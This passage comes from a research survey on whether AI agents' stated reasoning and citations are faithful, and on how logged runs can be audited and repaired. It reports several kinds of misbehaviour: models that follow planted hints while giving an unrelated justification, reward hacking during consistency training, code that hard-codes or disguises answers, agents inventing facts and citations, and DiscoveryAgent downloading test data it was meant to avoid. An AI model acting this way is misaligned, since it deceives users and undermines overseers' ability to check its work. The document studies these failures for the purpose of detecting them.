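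The keywords also inflate the difference because they include ordinary words such as "source", "consistent", "pattern" and "evaluation". These words are likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of thinking but unlikely to appear in a one-line answer.

In the more worrying cases, the answer gives a reason that the thinking text contradicts. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its thinking text that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. It still followed the hint to option D, and its visible answer justified D with an argument about dilute urine that did not appear in the thinking text. Young found this pattern by reading about 60 cases and does not estimate how common it is.

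The single-letter problem would not arise in research reports, because they explain their conclusions at length. The size of the gap in such reports is unknown.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

In all of these tests, the hint was part of the user's prompt. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared hints in the user's message with the same hints, word for word, in the result of a tool call, which is how a retrieved page would reach the model. They wrote questions on which people reasonably differ, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees, and used information about the user's outlook as the hint. Sometimes this was a plain summary, and sometimes the model had to infer the outlook from emails or browsing history.

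Among answers that matched the user's outlook, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 open-weight models, this decision appeared less often when the information came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also appeared less often when the model had to infer the outlook.

This is the most relevant hint study for retrieval systems, but it tested preferences rather than factual evidence, and the researchers wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model search. Some answers might also have leaned the same way without the cue, because the comparison answers only had to be noncommittal.

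As a possible remedy, Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. They measured how often answers followed the cue without any record of the decision to follow it. The instruction narrowed the gap in this rate between cues from tools and cues from the user's message on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the rate rose for cues from the user's message.

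### Tests for search agents

A search agent alternates between thinking, searching and reading before it answers. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, check the links between these stages:

- **Thinking to search:** does the query follow from a need that the thinking text identified?
- **Information to thinking:** does the next piece of thinking use the retrieved text accurately?
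- **Thinking to answer:** does the last piece of thinking support the answer?

A language model judges the first two. For short answers, software checks the third by looking for the answer's words in the thinking text. The lighthouse agent would pass all three if it wrote that it needed the electrification date, then searched for it, noted that Passage A gives 1931, and answered "1931".

The researchers applied the measures to agents that other teams had trained with rewards for correct answers. These are the results on HotpotQA for agents with 7 billion parameters:

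| Agent | Correct answers | Thinking to search | Information to thinking | Thinking to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for correct format | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

Accuracy hardly varied, unlike the other scores, which differed enormously. The second version of Search-R1 often issued its next query without discussing the documents it had just retrieved, yet it answered as many questions correctly as the first version. It evidently did not need a written discussion of the documents to produce its answers. Other agents that do write such discussions may not rely on them for their answers either.

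### Rewarding consistent reasoning

Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with some of these measures as rewards, a method they call VERITAS. The combined version used

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × (information to thinking) + 0.02 × (thinking to answer)

The researchers left out the first link because they considered it already strong, but DeSA's score on HotpotQA shows that it isn't strong in every agent. Using a large model to judge every training run would have been too slow, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgements on the second link. Its judgements matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples.

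Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, the results were:

| Training reward | Correct answers | Information to thinking | Thinking to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Plus information to thinking | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Plus thinking to answer | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Plus both | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The new rewards improved both kinds of consistency without reducing accuracy. The paper's headline gains of 14% and 7.7% are relative, and correspond to 8.5 and 6.2 percentage points.

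The results depended on when the researchers introduced each reward. In the main runs, they rewarded only correct answers during the first pass through the training data, then phased in the other rewards. When they rewarded the information-to-thinking score from the start, it reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%, about the same as without the extra reward. They describe this as reward hacking, where a model learns to score well on a measure without achieving what the measure is for.

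The small model that supplied the information-to-thinking reward during training also scored the final agents on that measure. Zhou and colleagues used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for their earlier comparison of existing agents. The accuracy gain is unaffected by this overlap between reward and evaluation, so it is better evidence that the training was useful.

All three measures compare one piece of text with another. An agent that knew the lighthouse date from training could retrieve Passage A, summarize it accurately, answer 1931 and score full marks on all three, even if the summary had no effect on its answer. VERITAS therefore produces more consistent text, but nobody has shown that it produces more faithful reasoning. Khan and Bhuyan found that outcome rewards alone did not reliably improve where agents placed their citations, which is a reason to test consistency and faithfulness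 separately.

A direct test would change "1931" to "1934" in the agent's summary, keep everything else the same and check whether the answer changed to match. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states the general requirement that information from the prompt should reach the answer through the reasoning. If a model goes straight from prompt to answer, its stated reasoning plays no part in producing the answer.

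### Rewarding accurate predictions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning for predicting what the model will do:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion.
2. A second model reads the question, reasoning and answer, and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue.
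3. The researchers run the first model without the cue to find out.
4. Training favours reasoning that led to a correct prediction. Where the reasoning misled the second model, the first model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, and a rewrite that leads to a correct prediction becomes a training example.

The model can keep deferring to professors, as long as its reasoning shows whether it did. It gains nothing by attributing every answer to the cue, because that would lead to wrong predictions whenever the cue made no difference.

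Training raised the second model's score at detecting the influence of cues by 35 points. The score combines the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers that the model identified correctly. Accuracy rose by only about two points when the changed inputs were ordinary variations on a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The improvement also did not carry over to cues against an answer instead of for one. The model may have learned to report a familiar kind of cue more than to describe its reasoning in general.

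This reward is still better than a reward for consistency, because it depends on the model's behaviour. For the lighthouse agent, it could reward the sentence "I relied on the county history" only if changing the date in Passage A changed the answer, so the agent that already knew the date would not earn the reward.

### Silence and false accounts

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments count incomplete accounts as false. A short text can't list everything that affected a large network, so leaving out a hint doesn't necessarily make the rest untrue.

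The reasoning of three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases, which reproduced the usual result. Replacing all of that reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the reasoning had mattered there. When each answer was sampled 16 times, Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra samples barely helped with hints hidden in data tags or visual marks.

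The objection is right that an omission alone does not prove the stated reasoning false. The other tests give weaker support for the reasoning. A reader normally sees one answer, and learns nothing from a disclosure in a sample that the system never showed. Reasoning can also mislead even when it affects the answer. In the forum-post example, the argument about a misprint might have led the model to answer 1925, so deleting it would change the answer. But the model would still have produced that argument because of the post.

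Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but regard any notable rate of unfaithfulness as dangerous. They set out four conditions for faithful reasoning:

- Each step affects the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on some hidden motive.
- The account includes every factor that was critical.
- The steps follow the proper standards for the task, such as logic or law.

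The last requirement is odd because an honest account of bad reasoning would fail it, and the paper itself calls it less than strict. The conditions are more useful for distinguishing two kinds of failure that a simple count of unmentioned hints would group together. If a model used a memorised shortcut and left it out, the account is incomplete but may still be useful once someone has checked it. If a hint decided the answer and the reasoning presents a different process, the account is actively misleading.

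Hints are also artificial, since few real questions come with a leaked answer. *CRoS* (2026) removes some of the noise by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance. But each such test still covers only the shortcut its designers thought of.

### Tests without a planted hint

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change facts already in the question. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

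The full method works as follows:

1. A language model lists the facts in a question and writes versions with each fact changed or removed.
2. The tested model answers every version 50 times.
3. The size of the shift in its answers gives each fact's actual effect.
4. The share of explanations that present the fact as a reason gives its claimed effect.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, where 1 means they match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

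On medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. One question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and asked how to manage her condition in the long term. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three of the facts compared as follows:

| Fact | Actual effect on the answer | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
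| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

This answers part of the objection about silence. Leaving out the patient's mental state might only make the explanations incomplete, but every explanation gave her vital signs as a reason, and the evidence contradicts that claim because they had little effect.

The scores are imprecise because each task had only 30 questions. The 90% interval for GPT-4o's medical score runs from 0.05 to 0.65. The models are old, and GPT-4o sometimes made errors when it wrote the altered questions. The method is also less reliable when facts are correlated, because changing one leaves the other in place, much as removing Passage A leaves Passage B.

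The approach would suit retrieval well, because the facts to change are already in the passages. For example, a county history might give a date as 1931 and a harbour authority might give it as 1934, and the model might choose 1931 with the stated reason that "the county history is the more authoritative". A researcher could swap the publishers' names and leave the dates where they are. The answer should usually change to 1934 if authority decided it. If the model still chooses 1931 and now calls the harbour authority more authoritative, the stated reason did not decide the date.

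## Audits of recorded runs, and the corrections they allow

Tests of stated reasoning run the model again with something changed. An auditor can also learn from a finished run if the system logged it. Suppose the lighthouse report wrongly gives the date as 1913. A full log shows whether the county history had the wrong year, the *extract* step miscopied it, or the *write* step swapped the digits, so an engineer knows which step to repair. Several recent studies test how well such audits work and whether the repairs help.

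### Checking each agent against its own inputs

Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents. A searcher finds pages and extracts or summarizes their text, a researcher writes cited notes from that text, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone, because both facts and citations can change each time one agent passes them to the next.

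Citation recall normally compares the finished report with its sources, which can reveal a bad citation but not which agent caused it. Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output only with the inputs that agent received, and assume those inputs are correct. If a searcher invents a fact and a researcher repeats it accurately, only the searcher fails the check.

A language model, GPT-5 mini, judges one sentence at a time:

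1. It copies out every part of the inputs that supports the sentence. If these parts together do not fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It identifies the citations attached to each part.
3. It sets aside the parts without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
4. It identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
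5. It keeps only the parts whose citations all appear in the sentence too. If these do not support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*.

Suppose the lighthouse orchestrator receives three notes. One dates the electric lamp to 1931 and cites Passage A, another gives the opening months and cites Passage B, and a third reports, without a citation, that the keepers disliked the new lamp. The orchestrator could then make each kind of error:

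| Error | Sentence in the report | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "The electric lamp of 1931 cost £900." | A |
| Uncited input reliance | "The keepers disliked the new lamp." | A |
| Uncited output | "The lighthouse got an electric lamp in 1931." | None |
| Insufficient citations | "The lighthouse got an electric lamp in 1931 and opens from May to September." | A |

A hallucination in this sense may still be true. In one report, an orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food and included points that were missing from its inputs. Some of these points appeared on the cited page, so Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model already knew the material. Such a sentence could pass a support check against the page, but comparing it with the log shows that the agent did not get it from the text it received. This comparison can expose an answer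 from memory without a new run, but only when the inputs lack the fact.

The method needs every agent's full inputs and outputs, which open-source systems can provide. To study closed products, *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) had to reconstruct runs from what the products' web pages displayed.

### Tracing one sentence to its origin

To trace an error, Hirsch and colleagues start with a sentence in the final report that its citations do not support. They test the orchestrator first. If it passes, software follows the supporting text back to the agent that wrote it and repeats the test, continuing until an agent fails or the software reaches a source page.

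One report stated that infrastructure made up roughly 6–7% of the assets of large public-pension investors and about 9% for public pension reserve funds. It cited an OECD report that does not support these figures. The algorithm works through the case as follows:

| Question | Orchestrator's sentence | Researcher's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Do the inputs support it? | Yes, the researcher's note has the same figures | Yes, other documents contain the figures |
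| Do the inputs with citations support it? | Yes, the note cites the OECD report | Yes, those documents have identifiable sources |
| Does the sentence have a citation? | Yes, the OECD report | Yes, the OECD report |
| Do the inputs with matching citations support it? | Yes | No, the figures came from elsewhere |
| Verdict | No mistake | Insufficient citations |

The researcher had documents that contained the figures but cited the wrong source, and the orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation. Comparing the final sentence with the OECD report would reveal the wrong citation, but the log also contains the documents needed to correct it.

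Other errors are harder to repair. In one run, a search tool's summary included a claim that a US Space Force office would share tracking data with civilian users, but this claim appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated it in a note with real web addresses attached, and the orchestrator summarized the note accurately. In another run, a researcher invented commands for a Google cloud service, and the orchestrator replaced them with a vague description that made the invention harder to notice.

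### Error rates in three systems

Hirsch and colleagues tested Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a leading deep research benchmark in May 2026. They ran each on 20 tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per type of agent per task. The first five rows give the share of sampled outputs with an error:

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
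| Extracted snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Search summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter (writes the first draft) | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Final-report errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

The gap in error rates between AI-Q's snippets and its search summaries is partly due to the test. A snippet copies text from one page and is automatically cited to that page, so it can fail only by losing important context. MS-Agent's summaries had an error rate of 0.9%, which shows that summarizing does not have to be as unreliable as it is in AI-Q. Each MS-Agent summary covers a single page, while AI-Q's combine up to three, so combining pages may cause many of AI-Q's errors. However, the two systems also use different software to write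 their summaries.

AI-Q's orchestrator had less than half the researcher's error rate but accounted for 84.7% of the errors traced from final reports. One reason is that every sentence in the report passes through the orchestrator, while many of the researcher's sentences go unused. The tracing method also tends to raise the orchestrator's share, because it checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first agent that fails. If the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, only the orchestrator's mistake would count. Correcting the orchestrator could therefore reveal errors made by earlier agents.

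The systems also made different kinds of mistakes. About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations, as did 99% of those traced to MS-Agent's. MS-Agent sometimes cited the identifiers of its own internal notes, which are useless to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of final-report errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small model with 20 billion parameters, and Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference, but they did not test this by running the same system with different models.

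The verdicts are uncertain. Two people independently labelled each of 50 AI-Q sentences, and a third settled disagreements. The automated method matched the final label 76% of the time (κ = 0.62), while agreement between the first two people was κ = 0.71. With only 50 sentences, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% is about 63% to 86%. The method chose the same supporting text as the annotators for 75% of the relevant sentences.

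The annotators' instructions describe only sentences from final reports, so the check apparently did not cover verdicts on researchers or searchers. Tracing an error through two agents also requires two correct verdicts, and both would be right about 58% of the time if mistakes were independent and equally common at both levels. The method is more useful for finding an unreliable part of a system than for determining which agent caused a particular error.

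### Finding the first mistake in a long run

A broader line of research aims to identify which step caused an agent to fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which a method finds the exact step, from agent accuracy, which requires only the right agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that direct screening by a language model found the right agent in 53% of hand-crafted logs from the Who&When benchmark, but the right step in only 19%.

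Even people can be unsure which mistake in a failed run is the right one to identify. *DCFA* (2026) describes it as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. Confirming that a mistake fits this description would require correcting that step and continuing the run.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 deep research runs and divided them into spans, such as a search for one fact or a comparison of candidates. Seven experts each spent more than 300 hours checking possible errors that language models had flagged. They counted an unsupported claim as an error if the agent later treated it as settled, but did not count failed searches or abandoned guesses.

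By this standard, 67.7% of all runs and 36.9% of successful runs contained an error. An agent could, for example, misread Passage C and still give the right date, 1931. Checking only final answers would miss such mistakes, which might matter on the next question.

The researchers turned 1,000 of these runs into a benchmark, TELBench, and built an auditor called DRIFT. It lists the agent's claims and where each one became important, then looks for evidence in the run. Finally, it marks the spans that relied on unsupported or contradicted claims. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model:

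| Auditor | F1 for error spans | First error found | First error found, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reading the whole run | 21.9% | 11.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 29.8% | 14.9% | 6.0% |
| DRIFT | 54.9% | 24.1% | 12.0% |

DRIFT more than doubled both overall scores but still missed the first error in about three quarters of the runs. The abstract's "up to 30 percentage points" refers to the gain in F1; the largest overall gain in finding the first error was 13.4 points. Newer models may do better, but real logs may be harder to audit, because Wang and colleagues kept only runs whose logs contained enough evidence to verify the error.

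### TRACE and the problem of distance

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that agents can fail without an error message. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) give the example of an assistant that helps a company check invoices. Its instructions still required a special review above $50,000, but the company had lowered the threshold to $25,000. The assistant approved a $45,000 invoice for ordinary processing, and every tool call succeeded. The mistake came to light only when the user complained that an internal audit had flagged the payment.

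TRACE searches the log for the cause of such complaints. A language model works backwards from the answer to the earliest step that explains the complaint. A second agent then reads the instructions and documents involved and recommends a correction.

TRACE reportedly identified the responsible step, or node, in 72.7% of 60 invented runs with known faults. This percentage does not correspond to a whole number of runs, so the calculation may have excluded some. On ten complex runs with 14 or 15 nodes, TRACE identified the responsible node in four, while a version that judged each node separately did so in two. Once a false threshold has entered a run, many later steps repeat it, and each can look like the origin when judged alone.

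TRACE also relies heavily on the agent's stated reasoning, such as a remark that it is following a particular document, and such remarks can be unfaithful. The invented runs may make the task easier than it would be in practice, because they contain convenient references to the faulty material.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. Their benchmark contains 1,351 runs labelled with the main cause of the agent's action, whether that was completing a task, doing something unsafe or refusing a request. They tried two simple methods. The incremental method adds the parts of the run in order and measures how much each one raises the probability of the final action. The other method applies leave-one-out scoring to parts of the run instead of passages.

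The incremental method ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9% of runs, and leave-one-out did so in 53.7%. Distance made a large difference to the leave-one-out results:

| Final action | Cause immediately before it | Cause further back |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 100% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | 94.6% | 44.6% |

The perfect score is not very informative, because those runs had only two candidates. The 12% may reflect the same redundancy that hides Passage A's effect when Passage B contains the same date. After an agent has acted on a user's request, what the user wanted is often clear from later messages, so removing the original request may have little effect. The incremental method's 46.9% on the same runs fits this explanation.

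These are reference methods, and better ones may follow. The labels came mainly from language models, with human review. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have more than one plausible explanation.

### DiscoveryAgent's audit agents

An auditor can also start from a finished claim and check it against the log. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that analyses scientific data over many rounds, and a scientist can choose the hypothesis for each round. The system saves every query, result and version of the code. Separate audit agents can search these records to answer questions about the research. In one mode they can only read the records, and in another they can also rerun analyses in a separate folder, which leaves the originals unchanged.

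To test the read-only mode, the researchers took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report on classifying variable stars and corrupted 25 of them, for example by inflating a result, removing a caveat or describing a check that never took place. They repeated this with five different selections, and did the same for two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

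The auditor reached an F1 score of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with only the corrupted report, so the records evidently helped. But the size of the drop partly reflects the auditor's caution in flagging claims. Half the claims were false, so an auditor that flagged every claim would have scored 0.67.

The auditor did less well with the other systems' records, even when these contained the right information. In the Kosmos report, one corruption raised the share of stars with data in a colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true figure. The organisation of a record therefore seems to matter as well as its completeness. The claims also differed between systems, but a later adjustment for difficulty did not remove DiscoveryAgent's advantage.

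This benchmark tests whether a report matches its records, which is easier than testing whether the research was sound. If the original analysis used the wrong formula, the report could still match the log. Audit agents helped find some errors of this kind elsewhere. In a genetics project, they found that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which undermined that round's conclusion.

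### Eight reviewers

Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people. They inserted 36 errors into an AI-written paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's runs. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review it. All eight received the paper and code, and four of them also received the saved records and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
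|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported, in total | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different inserted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper's headline result is that reviewers with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as the comparison group, an average of 3.50 each against 0.25. The four people in the comparison group found only one error in total, and one more would have halved the ratio to seven. Even the reviewers with audit agents each found only about a tenth of the inserted errors.

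The comparison also changed two things at once. The first group could not use AI tools, while the second had an AI assistant and the full records. A third group with an ordinary coding assistant but no saved records would show how much the records added. Without that group, the study suggests that AI help makes reviewers more effective but gives little evidence about the value of the records.

### Repairs based on logs

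Finding a fault gives people control only if they can correct it and get the intended result. TRACE reports a "fix effectiveness" of 82%, which is the share of cases in which the system recommended the right kind of change to the right file. The evaluation did not apply the changes and run the agent again, so this figure does not measure whether the corrections work.

Hirsch and colleagues did try two repairs on AI-Q. The first replaced the researchers' notes, which had the highest error rate, with the original snippets from the pages those notes cited. The second added an instruction telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations. They tested each repair separately on 50 questions:

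| Version of AI-Q | Report quality | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| New instruction | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

Both repairs raised recall by about 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7 points, with almost no change in report quality. The figures after ± are standard errors. If the versions' results were independent, the standard error of each gain in recall would be 5 to 6 points, about as large as the gain. Comparing the versions question by question might give a clearer result, but Hirsch and colleagues report only averages. The evidence that using snippets improved precision is somewhat stronger, with a gain of 6.5 points and a standard error of about 3.6.

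After the new instruction, uncited output also fell as intended, from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation errors must have become a larger share. The orchestrator was apparently adding citations more often but not always choosing a complete set. The researchers' share of final-report errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, as one would expect if fewer of the orchestrator's mistakes were hiding theirs.

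Replacing the notes is a good example of a repair that step logs make possible, because the final report alone would not have shown that snippets were more reliable than notes. The new instruction depends less on a log, since a developer could have thought of it after seeing uncited sentences in the report. Neither repair has been compared with changes an experienced developer might make without the audit.

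Saved records also let people undo part of a run. While DiscoveryAgent was building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, it downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The researchers restored the state saved at the end of Round 5, blocked the relevant websites and continued from Round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

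This kept the earlier work and removed a known source of contamination, which would not have been possible with only the final report. But this is a single incident, and the evidence for improving cited reports comes from one system and 50 questions. To separate a correction's effect from ordinary variation between runs, researchers would need to restart many runs from the same saved state, with and without the correction.

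## Re-running, proving and authenticating the process

An audit of a recorded run will be wrong if the log is wrong or someone has edited it. Outsiders can rely less on the log by running the explanation, if it is a program, or by rerunning the pipeline and comparing the results. They can also ask for cryptographic evidence that nobody changed the log, or that a particular model produced the output.

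### Explanations that run

A model can write a program or database query for ordinary software to run, instead of answering a question directly. If the question is how many lighthouses got electric light before 1940, a reader can inspect the query that counted them and run it again.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, measured the downside of requiring a model to write a program, using the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Gemini 3.5 Flash either produced the resulting grid directly or wrote a program to produce it. A program counted as an explanation if it reproduced all the example pairs.

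The model solved 93 puzzles (77%) when it only had to answer and at most 68 (57%) when it had to write a program. Part of the gap came from requiring programs in a custom language of 91 functions. But even when ordinary Python programs also counted, the model solved 21 puzzles only by answering directly and nine only by writing a program. The gap was wider with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 110.2 out of 120 when it answered directly with eight samples per grid and 73.0 when it wrote eight Python programs per puzzle.

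Programs saved some computation because software can test them on the worked examples without calling the model, so the system can stop early. Stopping after two different programs had passed saved up to 38% of the permitted model calls, or up to 49% when a search algorithm also modified the programs. Direct answers still needed fewer calls. They scored 63.8 with about 1.4 calls per puzzle, while the two program methods needed 5.2 and 9.9 calls to score slightly higher.

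A program that fitted all the worked examples could still be wrong. The system found such a program for 106 puzzles but solved no more than 68, so at least 38 of these explanations failed on the new grid. Similarly, a database query can run without error and still count the wrong thing.

### Programs written around an answer

A model can also choose an answer first and then write a program that returns it. For the lighthouse question, a one-line program that prints "1931" would always give the right answer but explain nothing. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having a model answer first and then write a program to explain its answer, as a possible way to reduce the cost. The worked examples in their puzzles would at least constrain such a program, but a question about one lighthouse has no worked examples.

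Models write programs like this even without being asked to. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) studied a common method in which a model writes a new program for each question. On tasks suited to programming, more than half of Gemini 2.0 Flash's programs contained the answer. In one program meant to count objects in a picture, the model set two counts to zero, reasoned about the picture in the comments, and then hard-coded the counts as 2 and 1, giving a total of 3 when the correct answer was 1. The paper's own method checks each program for such faults and has the model revise it, which reduced faulty programs on these tasks by 65.1%.

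Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, gave three inexpensive models 992 mathematical problems and told them not to insert known answers. Of the 7,593 pieces of code the models wrote, 38.4% did not compute the value they returned. In one set of 792, the code scrambled the problem's number into another number that looked like a result. That number was never correct, but a search for hard-coded answers would not have found this code.

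Changing the input exposes most of these tricks. If someone edits Passage A to say 1907, a program that extracts the year from the passage returns 1907, while one written to print "1931" still prints 1931. The result is easier to interpret than it would be for a language model, because the program can draw only on its code and input.

Some systems generate the written explanation from the program's own steps. In *Moxia* (2026), which solves mathematical problems, each piece of code records the operations it performs, and a separate component turns that record into prose without seeing the problem. This makes the explanation faithful to the calculation, but it doesn't ensure that the calculation is right. For one counting question, the language model supplied only two numbers and the code did the rest, but the model could still have misread the question and supplied the wrong numbers.

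The guarantee also disappears if the system doesn't use the program's result. *KG2Code* (2026) answers questions by running code over a knowledge graph, but if the code fails, it takes the answer from the comments the model wrote in the code. Readers need to know whether an answer came from running the code or from the comments.

### Taking the model out of a step

A semantic operator normally calls a language model for every row of a table. In *From Interpretation to Compilation*, Dong and Wang (2026) call the model once per operator. Given the instruction and the column names, the model writes a short Python function that ordinary software applies to every row. For "beginner-friendly courses related to machine learning", the function looks for terms such as "Machine Learning", "ML" and "AI" in the title and subject, and checks that the difficulty is "beginner".

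Dong and Wang compared these functions with row-by-row judgements from the same model, GPT-5 mini, on 100 queries for each type of operator. The two agreed on 91% of items for filters, 91% for maps (which turn each row into a new value) and 99% for joins. On ten more complex queries about films, the functions cut model calls from 601 to 10 and the cost from 19.5 to 5.8 cents. Average accuracy rose from 81% to 98%, but only six queries produced usable scores, and the whole gain came from three queries that matched pairs of records.

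The course filter shows why such steps are easier to verify and control. "ML" also occurs in "HTML", so the function would accept a beginners' course on building web pages. Anyone who reads the code can find this mistake, correct it and predict the effect. A model judging each row might avoid this mistake, but if it made a different one, nobody could find the cause by reading code.

This approach suits rules about words, numbers and matching keys better than judgements that need general knowledge. A compiled lighthouse filter might require the word "electric" and so wrongly drop an archive page about "conversion to mains power". An auditor could still find out exactly why the page was dropped.

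Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a similar division of work in a system that turns logs of industrial shifts into structured reports. In the first version, a model wrote the whole report. Every report was in a valid format, but none contained all the required sections with actual content. The developers then went through the output fields one by one and found that software could copy more than half of them, such as times and severity levels, straight from the log. The new version works in four passes:

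1. Software copies those fields.
2. The model makes only the remaining judgements, such as how to classify an event, and attaches each to the identifier of a log entry.
3. Software combines the two. If the model has returned a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and records the discrepancy.
4. The model links the report's conclusions to log entries.

The share of complete reports rose to 47%, then to 100% after the developers changed the software to state explicitly when a section had nothing to report. They tested only synthetic logs, and a complete report can still contain a misclassified event. The fourth pass most resembles citation, and Microsoft describes it as the least validated.

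A research pipeline could have software copy titles, web addresses and quotations from saved pages. This would prevent invented quotations, although the model could still choose misleading ones.

### Replaying a run

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways to repeat a run. In a live rerun, the agent uses its tools again, so a different result may come from the agent or from a change on the web. In a controlled replay, the tools return saved responses, so the replay needs a rule for requests that were not made in the original run. If the lighthouse agent searches for "Carrow Head 1934" only in the replay, the record contains no results to return. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder with a replay mode that stops with an error whenever the agent departs from the record in this way.

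A good operator log holds most of what a controlled replay needs, such as the model version, prompts, settings and saved sources. The replay also needs the software that runs the model, the tool definitions and the rule for when to stop. The prompts must include anything a template adds, and the settings must be the ones the provider received.

Small omissions can matter when re-running a model. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone made outputs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts.

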